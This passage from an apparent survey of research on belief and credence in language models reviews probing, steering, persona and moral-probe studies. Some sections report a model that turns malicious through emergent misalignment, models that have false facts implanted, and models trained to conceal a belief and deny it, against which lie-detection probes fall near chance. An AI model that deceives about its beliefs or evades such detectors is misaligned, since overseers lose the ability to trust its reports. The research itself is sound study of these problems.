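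To test whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, the researchers steered an open model, Gemma 3 27B, using the difference between its average activations on two sets of 25 questions. The model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on one set and preferred it less on the other. It had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the difference did not come from comparing right answers with wrong ones. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5 percent of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0 percent when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, as we would expect if steering raised its confidence without adding to its knowledge.

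The vector may encode a reluctance to abstain as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26.2 percent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the decision they wanted to explain.

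In another test they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence affected the decision. This is closer to the role of a credence, since a model that is 60 percent confident should answer if the threshold is 50 percent and abstain if it is 70 percent. But the behaviour was fragile. Gemma hardly responded to the threshold until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and kept the one that worked best.

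Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied conflicts between two answers. For example, they told Llama and Gemma models that George Auriol, who worked in Paris, worked in London, and then asked where he worked. To measure how strongly each answer was present while the model reasoned, they replaced the x in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the model's activations and counted how often the resulting text mentioned Paris or London. When they attributed false claims to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post, the false answer became more dominant.

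They then took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. This shifted the balance between the two final answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Such a shift could happen without changing which answer the model gave. Since the researchers injected a representation of a concept such as London, they may also have made the word more likely without changing any attitude to the proposition that Auriol worked there.

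### Learning what a traveller wants

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, used a flight recommendation task in which the correct decision can be calculated from beliefs about the traveller's preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a traveller and then learns which one the traveller prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. An ideal assistant keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. A flight's utility is the sum of its scores on the four features, each multiplied by the traveller's weight for that feature.

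For example, suppose the assistant is certain that the traveller gives speed a weight of 0.5, but is unsure whether the traveller gives cheapness a weight of 1 or 0. Flight A scores 0.8 for cheapness and 0.2 for speed, and flight B scores 0.2 for cheapness and 0.9 for speed. If the assistant has a credence of 0.75 that the traveller cares about cheapness, A has an expected utility of 0.70 and B has 0.60, so the assistant recommends A. If its credence is 0.25, A has 0.30 and B has 0.50, so it recommends B.

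The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the travellers' actual choices. In both, probes could recover probabilities for the traveller's preferences from the middle layers onward, though more accurately in the first.

To change a belief, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the ideal assistant was surest that the traveller had a certain preference. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own activations at 33 tokens and eight consecutive layers. They calculated whether the new belief should change the recommendation. Their score weights cases where it should and cases where it should not equally, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

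| | Trained on the ideal assistant | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement when researchers calculated the recommendation from the decoded belief | 86% | 78% |
| Score after injecting the model's own version of the belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Score after injecting the other model's version | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The first model's recommendations mostly followed the injected belief, while a random vector of the same length barely changed them. Injecting a belief hardly changed the second model's recommendations, although probes could decode its beliefs. The researchers got better recommendations than the second model's own by calculating expected utilities from those decoded beliefs, so the model had encoded information about the traveller that it didn't use.

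Even in the first model, injecting the belief worked best at around layers 15 to 22 and had no effect in the upper layers, where probes could still read it. By then the model had probably already passed the information to the token where it chooses a flight, so the copy at the earlier tokens no longer mattered. Researchers who choose a layer only because a probe works well there could pick a state that the model has finished using. Editing a single token at a single layer also had no effect, so an experiment limited to such edits would have wrongly suggested that the model never used the belief.

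This is the best evidence so far that a language model can use a graded state as a belief, because the researchers used the state to predict both when the decision should change and when it should not. But that model was trained specifically to imitate an ideal reasoner on this task. The model trained on actual choices, the more usual method, did not pass the test.

### Changing a belief by degrees

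If a state is a credence, a small change in it should usually have a smaller effect than a large one. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this with small transformers trained on sequences produced by two simple automata that respond to each other's outputs. As in Shai and colleagues' experiment, an ideal observer can calculate the probability of each automaton's hidden states from the sequence. Linear probes recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, and those for the two automata lay in separate parts of the activation.

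In a test they call belief patching, Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part for one automaton with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's predictions nearly matched those of an ideal observer with the substituted belief. By their measure, the patch closed about 98 percent of the gap between an edit with no effect and the network's normal accuracy. When they mixed the old and new beliefs, the predictions were intermediate.

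Suppose an automaton has two hidden states and outputs "x" 90 percent of the time in the first and 10 percent in the second. If we raise the probability of the first state from 0.2 to 0.8, the predicted probability of "x" should rise from 0.26 to 0.74. If we raise it only to 0.5, the prediction should be 0.5. An internal state of the model that only marked the more likely option could not produce these values. However, the method did not work for some of the processes the researchers tried.

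A belief about the hidden state is easy to confuse with a prediction of the next token. They can differ because two sequences may make the same next token likely but have different implications for later ones. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in ordinary language models given at least 15,000 tokens from a process with hidden states. The researchers used linear probes to recover an ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states from the models' activations, then compared the results with those expected if the models tracked only the next token.

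### When beliefs and actions disagree

Language model agents have to combine what they represent with what they are trying to achieve. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn in text. The agent must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole maze, writes out its reasoning and moves left, right, up or down.

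The researchers trained probes to predict the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open, then tested them on situations outside the training set. Before the model reasoned, the probes were always right about the key and the door, and were within one square of the agent's position 95.5 percent of the time.

They then compared the probed beliefs with the moves. They used the model's choices to infer how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the probed belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose the probed belief is 0.7 that the agent is at square A and 0.3 that it is at B. Moving up is worth 10 from A and 0 from B, and moving left is worth 4 from A and 6 from B. The expected values are 7 for up and 4.6 for left, so moving left leaves a gap of 2.4.

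Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves became more consistent with its probed beliefs. Those beliefs did not become more precise, since the probes for position and for the key and door were less accurate after reasoning.

The size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which are uncertain. The value model predicted only 29.2 percent of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from mistakes about what the agent was trying to achieve, especially before reasoning.

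Other evidence of a gap does not depend on those values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into the wall anyway. The researchers also asked the model about its situation at intermediate points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but one of its six reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases.

Editing the model's written reasoning changed its moves much more often than editing its activations did. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if its confidence in its first choice was below 70 percent. Even at a confidence of 95 percent or more, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction.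 Replacing the entire activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected 20.8 percent of decisions. But these activation edits targeted the choice of a move, not the probed beliefs about position, key and door, so they don't show that those beliefs had no effect on the model's moves. A model that reasons in writing can also reread its earlier text, which may undo the effect of an edit to a few activations.

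### A belief inferred from sixteen answers

Researchers can also test whether a model acts on a degree of belief without locating any internal state, by checking whether one degree of belief explains many different decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Bryan Wilder, does this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. This approach fits the view, discussed in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, that behaviour comes first.

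For each of 500 cases per setting, the researchers asked for 16 outputs, including a stated probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They assumed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16. The probability of a decision to act, such as ordering a test, is then given by

log-odds(act) = a + b × log-odds(z),

where a and b depend on the question and b is positive, so a higher belief always makes acting more likely. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

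The stakes also varied between decisions. If missing a case of kidney disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the expected loss is 9z without the test and 1 − z with it, so the model should order the test when z is above 0.1. The researchers described the same choice in three ways: as a probability threshold, as the losses from two kinds of error, and as a bet.

For the most capable models, z predicted the other answers well, even for descriptions and settings not used to fit the formula. Weaker models often responded differently to equivalent descriptions and tended to require a higher degree of belief before betting. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers show.

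For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of z's predictive improvement over guessing. A stated probability is more than imitation if it also predicts when the model will order a test or accept a bet.

The degree of belief also depended on the reasoning the model had already written. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in what they had written.

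This is good evidence that capable models weigh something like a credence against the stakes, which probing studies rarely test. It can't show whether a single internal state is responsible. That wouldn't matter on a dispositionalist account of credence, but a representationalist would still want to find the state and change it.

### Testing the four criteria together

Most studies test only one or two of the four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with linear probes on whole-layer activations and on the outputs of single attention heads.

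Large models did well on accuracy because their activations strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also met the use criterion, because steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, and probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence, which Mendozza and Søgaard measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, and they conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

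Passing several tests together is more impressive than passing each in a different model or with a different probe. But coherence matters most in deciding whether a state is a credence, since a state whose readings don't behave like probabilities might still be an all-or-nothing belief. As in the museum example, the result for use would support belief more strongly if a decision changed than if a verdict did.

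### Use without introspection or belief

A model can use a state without being able to report it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report how dominant each of two competing answers is in their activations. They showed a model 30 questions labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to readings of its own activations, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. On the factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. After the researchers injected the false answer, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high on 47 percent of questions, up from 17 percent.

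Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this does not show introspection. They trained simple classifiers using only the models' initial vectors for two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels with 50 to 57 percent accuracy, at least as well as the models did. The models could therefore have predicted the labels from the questions without monitoring their own states.

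The injection experiment shows that the model's reports depend on its activations, but so does everything else it writes. Singh and colleagues require evidence that the model represents its own states as such, not just that those states influence its answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* finds that models have only a limited ability to report the features that drive their choices. However, a lack of introspection does not count against a credence, since people also act on degrees of belief that they cannot report accurately.

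It is harder to show that a state is a belief rather than a desire, because both influence action. In the flight experiment, researchers injected a state that they interpreted as the belief that the traveller prefers, for example, cheap flights. The model recommended flights that suited this preference, but it might have done the same if the state had been its own preference for recommending cheap flights. Because the task was always to recommend the best flight for the traveller, the two explanations make the same prediction.

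To test whether the state is a belief about the traveller or a preference for recommending cheap flights, researchers could inject the same state and ask the model which flight the traveller would like least. The model should tend to name an expensive flight if the state is a belief, but still lean towards a cheap one if it is a preference.

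## How readings change with context, persona and training

A language model may tell one user that the Earth orbits the Sun and tell another, who has asked it to play Aristotle, that the Sun orbits the Earth. If researchers find a state in its activations that functions as a credence, that credence could belong to the weights, to the model in one conversation, or to the character the model is playing.

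These possibilities lead to different predictions. If a belief belongs to the weights, it should be present in every conversation and change only for good reason. If it belongs to the model in one conversation, it may be absent from others but should stay the same when the model changes roles within that conversation. If it belongs to a character, it should change whenever the character does.

### Authors and characters

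*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing chatbot behaviour as role-play. This lets us say that a character believes or deceives without assuming that the underlying model has the human traits those words usually imply.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea into an account of training. A model that learns to predict text also learns to simulate many characters, because what people write depends on their beliefs and goals. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mainly talk to. In one of their examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To write the story, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes as well as what is true.

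Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to a character in a story, but more questionable to attribute them to the language model, which is more like the story's author. The difference matters when the Assistant gives a wrong answer. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be wrong too. A probe might help to distinguish these cases in a language model, because a model that is only portraying a mistaken character should still represent the correct temperature somewhere.

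Part of the evidence for this account is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training selects a character, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the user explicitly requests insecure code in the training prompts, the model doesn't become malicious.

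This evidence concerns how the model represents the Assistant. It does not settle whether the model has other beliefs, which Marks and colleagues leave open. The model might be like an actor who has his own aims, or like a simulation engine that has none. If it is like an actor, a probe could detect either the Assistant's beliefs or the model's own.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He attributes quasi-beliefs to this entity. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. The essay *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the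 person typing, and that we must eventually decide whether language models have real beliefs and desires. An internal state with the role of a credence would be one reason to think that they have more than the quasi-desires attributed to ELIZA.

Chalmers also distinguishes playing a role from realizing it. An actor can play Aristotle without having his beliefs, whereas a system that realized the role would have those beliefs and rely on them in whatever it did. A chatbot might realize the Assistant role but only play Aristotle.

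### Evidence in the context

A credence should change when the conversation contains evidence, so a change in a reading is not always a sign of role-play. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that a museum is open on Mondays. A user then describes a sign on the door that is 20 times as likely to be there if the museum is closed that day as if it is open. The odds that it is open fall from 9:1 to 9:20, so the credence should fall to 0.31. If the user then asks the model to write dialogue for a guide who insists that the museum is open, the credence should stay at 0.31, because the request is not evidence about opening hours.

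Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to the right parts of a context. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise, such as that four children are playing in some water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. The premise effect is

PE = p(hypothesis after the premise) − p(hypothesis alone),

where p is the probe's output. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters and divided the resulting change by PE. For example, if the output is 0.5 for the hypothesis alone, 0.8 after the premise and 0.65 after random characters, the error is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant text often changed their outputs too, and some changes were in the wrong direction.

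The right response is not always clear. The prompts described each premise as correct or incorrect, and a model could either accept this description or rely on its own opinion of the premise. It has to accept the description when the premise is about a picture it cannot see. But if the prompt describes "New York is in the northern hemisphere" as incorrect, the model has good reason to disagree. Researchers therefore need to know what a model already believes before they can judge whether it has updated well.

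Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for the premise along the truth direction and measured the effect on the hypothesis. Their results suggest that the direction helps carry an inference from one sentence to the next. This supports the idea that the state interacts with other states as a belief would, although irrelevant text also affects it.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

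Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed readings over several turns. They asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and trained a logistic probe on its activations at the "Yes" or "No" answer. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. The sum of these differences, which they call the margin, is negative if the probe scores false answers higher overall.

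In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the conversation included two examples of wrong answers. The factual probe's margin became negative, as did the margin of a probe trained on ethical questions. Both probes may have detected the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally also the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day conversations, labelled with the true answers, to the factual probe's training data to find a direction that did not depend on this instruction.

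They then gave Gemma transcripts of conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's answers to questions related to chakras also fell, from 78 percent to 0, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

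Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues makes it less likely that the model changed its beliefs because of bad evidence, namely the transcript's many claims about chakras. They used a script in which two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, with Gemma taking each part in turn. After a few turns, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A person who listens to a debate may change her mind, but she doesn't do so every time the other side speaks. Content alone had much less effect. The readings hardly changed after Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a change in its knowledge or beliefs.

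The probe may also be detecting whether an answer suits the speaker, rather than whether the model believes it, because it used activations at an answer the model had apparently just given. Training on opposite-day conversations would remove only one version of this problem. The researchers also tested few conversations. The chakra results are clearer than those on whether a chatbot is conscious, because the "factual" answer to that question is disputed.

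The readings changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, more in the 12-billion version, and somewhat more still in the 27-billion version. Pushing the activations along the same direction had opposite effects on the answers at different points in some conversations. An intervention that shows how a model uses a state at the start of a conversation may therefore not show how it uses that state later.

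### Fifteen historical personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a character takes on the character's beliefs. Their 15 personas were ten historical people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false claims that it would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that it would have rejected. If a model adopted the persona's beliefs, the truth probe's scores should rise for the claims the persona would have believed but not for those it would have rejected.

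Scores from different models are not directly comparable, so the researchers converted them to a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false),

where s is the raw score and m_false and m_true are the average scores of false and true statements. If the averages are −2 and 3, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.4. This number gives a position between two averages and does not mean that the model has a credence of 0.4.

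Sturgeon and colleagues compared several ways of changing a model. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. In character training, which was more thorough, they wrote a short constitution for each persona, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the constitution, and then trained it on the persona's reflections about itself. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice.

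They also tested the models' behaviour. They made a model assert a false claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in calibrated score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in related answers |
|---|---|---|---|
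| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rise for emergent misalignment is in "historical evil" claims, which deny atrocities or praise the people responsible. The other two rows cover claims that the persona would have believed. The figure of 0.124 is also not quite comparable with the others, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere describe it as the rise relative to claims the persona would have rejected, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, which they used for emergent misalignment, the relative rise was 0.201.

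Persona fine-tuning produced convincing characters without changing the readings much. The models identified themselves as the persona 98 percent of the time, but usually withdrew its false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. They defended 65 percent of the claims that were true both in the persona's time and today, so they weren't simply giving in to pressure. This is what we would expect from a model that plays a role without realizing it.

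After character training, the models defended many more of the persona's false beliefs, but only 13.5 percent of the false claims the persona would have rejected. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This looks like partial realization of the role, though the readings changed less in Qwen 3 8B.

The results for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. The models defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary factual ones whose scores had hardly changed, so part of the 56 percent may reflect a general tendency to defend claims. But that tendency alone would not explain why they defended only 35 percent of true claims.

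Training can also rotate the truth direction, so a probe trained on the original model may be inaccurate on the new one. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. After character training, both the old and new probes gave higher readings for the persona's false beliefs, but only the new one gave lower readings for modern truths.

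Even a prompt can shift the scores of true and false statements alike. When the researchers told Llama to play a persona, the raw scores at layer 30 fell by 2.38 for simple truths, by 1.88 for false claims the persona would have rejected, and by 0.91 for false claims the persona would have believed. We could easily mistake a fall in one statement's score for a loss of belief if we did not compare it with the scores of other statements in the same context.

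Within persona-fine-tuned models, the probe's score also predicted which claims a model would defend. The models defended about 7 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those that scored one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it suggests that the score carries some information about a model's commitment to a claim.

The conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's readings, while playing Darwin changed little. The content of the prompts is a more likely explanation than the placement of the claims and answers. The chakra transcript contained many assertions on the topic, while an instruction to be Darwin doesn't mention the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's message, and Lampinen and colleagues placed answers in the model's own turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved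 the claims to the model's turn.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can also try to make a model believe a particular falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used two main methods on Llama 3.3 70B. In one, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. In the other, they trained Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with ordinary web text.

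With both the prompt and the documents, the model relied on the claim in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. A standard truth probe also scored most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradicted basic knowledge. On this evidence, the two methods seem to have produced the same belief.

The researchers challenged the models by telling them to answer according to what they actually believed, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. A truth probe can therefore give a high reading for a claim that the model would abandon when challenged. Training did not always produce a consistent belief either. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the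 law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Philosophers would call this fragmented belief.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes on these and other statements, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text, so the probes could have caught the falsehoods from traces of that style rather than because the model disbelieved them.

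In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to instil beliefs with the convenience of a prompt and the depth of training on documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a labelled field before its documents. When they then put new facts in the field, the trained model treated them as its own knowledge in 86 percent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

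Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating activations from the middle layers into words and counting terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. Yet the trained model abandoned the false fact more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about that fact alone. The absence of an internal sign of disbelief therefore does not show that a belief is stable.

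Implanted beliefs can also affect choices. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents that differed in the motives they attributed to people who use chatbots, such as helping others or exploiting them. They fitted a truth direction to the original model using statements about cities and Spanish words. Along this direction, each trained copy represented the claims from its own documents as more true than those from the other sets, and this held when they tested negated claims.

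The copies then played a game in which they could send up to $10 to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person who had cheated others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. This looks like distrust of people, but differences in expected returns do not explain all of its choices. It sent $3.70 to chatbot users with a good record, while the copy trained on documents about helpful users sent them about $8.60, although both copies expected almost the same return on $10. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether changing the state along the truth direction would affect the amount sent.

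These studies bear on whose belief a reading detects. If a belief disappears when a prompt is removed or someone challenges it, it belongs at most to the conversation. A belief that persists through new conversations and counterarguments is more likely to belong to the model, though it could also belong to a character that training has made permanent.

### Models trained to hide a belief

A model that conceals its beliefs provides a harder test, because its answers and beliefs should differ. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) first examined models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically.

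They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. One was trained to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did so. On tasks unlike those in training, the two versions of Qwen used for these gender experiments relied on the hidden belief in 60 and 78 percent of cases on average.

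Cooney and colleagues then tested several lie detectors. The Apollo probe uses activations from the model's answer. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it has just lied. A third method uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.50 is chance.

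| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The activations still contained some information about lying, since the Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Its poor accuracy therefore came partly from a badly placed threshold. Training was not the only cause of the poor results, because the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method were also near chance when the researchers gave a model the gender secret in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that case, so its decline probably does come from training.

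These probes look for lying in general, so a probe for a particular proposition, such as "The user is female", might succeed where they fail. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector's success on models told to lie is a poor guide to whether it will work on models that have learned to lie.

Another model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that researchers can test whether a detector finds a hidden belief only if they already have another way to establish that the model has it. If a model's reasoning did not reveal the belief, researchers would have to rely on indirect tasks like the French translation.

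## What probes and interventions find for moral statements

Researchers who train a probe on statements about cities can look up which ones are true. No such record exists for moral statements, so they train moral probes on something else, such as whether a text raises a moral matter or whether annotators approve of what it describes. What the probe detects depends on this choice, and there are at least four possibilities:

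- The text concerns morality. "Thoughtful people disagree about euthanasia" does, although it doesn't judge anyone.
- The text describes something good or bad. Setting off on a climb without checking the rope is bad, but mainly because it is imprudent.
- People approve of the conduct. Many societies have approved of slavery.
- A moral proposition is true, such as the proposition that slavery was wrong in those societies too.

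A statement can score differently depending on which of these properties a probe tracks. "Torturing prisoners is wrong" describes bad conduct, so a probe for good conduct should give it a low score. But the sentence is true, so a truth probe should give it a high one. Both probes should give "Torturing prisoners is not wrong" a low score. This assumes that moral claims can be true or false, which some philosophers deny. Only the truth probe's score is a candidate for a credence in a moral proposition.

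### Early work

Early studies did not separate these properties. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a large set of short scenarios labelled to reflect common moral judgements, which researchers have since used to train and test models. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported one of the first moral directions. They found that a language model's sentence vectors are arranged in a way that fits people's sense of right and wrong.

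Others studied individual neurons, which are units within a model's layers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports that Schacht and Lanquillon called a neuron moral if it responded differently to moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control. A neuron could pass this test because it responds to whether something is good or bad in general, or to whether people approve of it. Most of the later studies that Liga and colleagues review have the same weakness, because they don't compare moral judgements with other kinds of judgement.

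### Probes for moral topics

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory holds that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later version, liberty. Two studies from 2026 looked for these concerns in models' activations.

The later paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026), used a separate linear probe for each of the six concerns to distinguish sentences that involve the concern from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, every probe reached 100 percent accuracy at some layer, but each was tested on only eight pairs of sentences.

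The six directions were distinct but related. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.23 and 0.27 in the layers where the directions were stable. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and grammaticality, had an average similarity of 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the moral directions may share emotional charge rather than morality.

These probes detect a statement's topic. Their training would not enable them to distinguish a kind act from a cruel one, because both involve care.

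Reblitz-Richardson also studied 300 dilemmas, each of which sets two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. For each of the 15 pairs of concerns, a new probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral texts. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the probe's direction d, scaled to length 1, lies in the plane defined by the directions for the two concerns:

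S = ‖projection of d onto the plane‖².

If d has components of 0.25 and 0.24 along two perpendicular axes in that plane, S is 0.25² + 0.24² ≈ 0.12. The average S was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes defined by concerns that the dilemma did not involve. The two concerns usually contributed about equally. So a dilemma's direction partly overlaps with the directions for both concerns, but most of it lies outside their plane. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a verdict it has already reached.

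The experiment supports the positive half of this conclusion better than the negative half. The probes compared dilemmas with neutral texts. They never compared a dilemma resolved in favour of care with the same dilemma resolved in favour of authority, so they could not have found a verdict even if the model had reached one. Part of the remainder is probably style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the single-concern sentences are plain statements. The result shows that a probe can recognize moral dilemmas with 94 percent accuracy without carrying any information about what the nurse should do.

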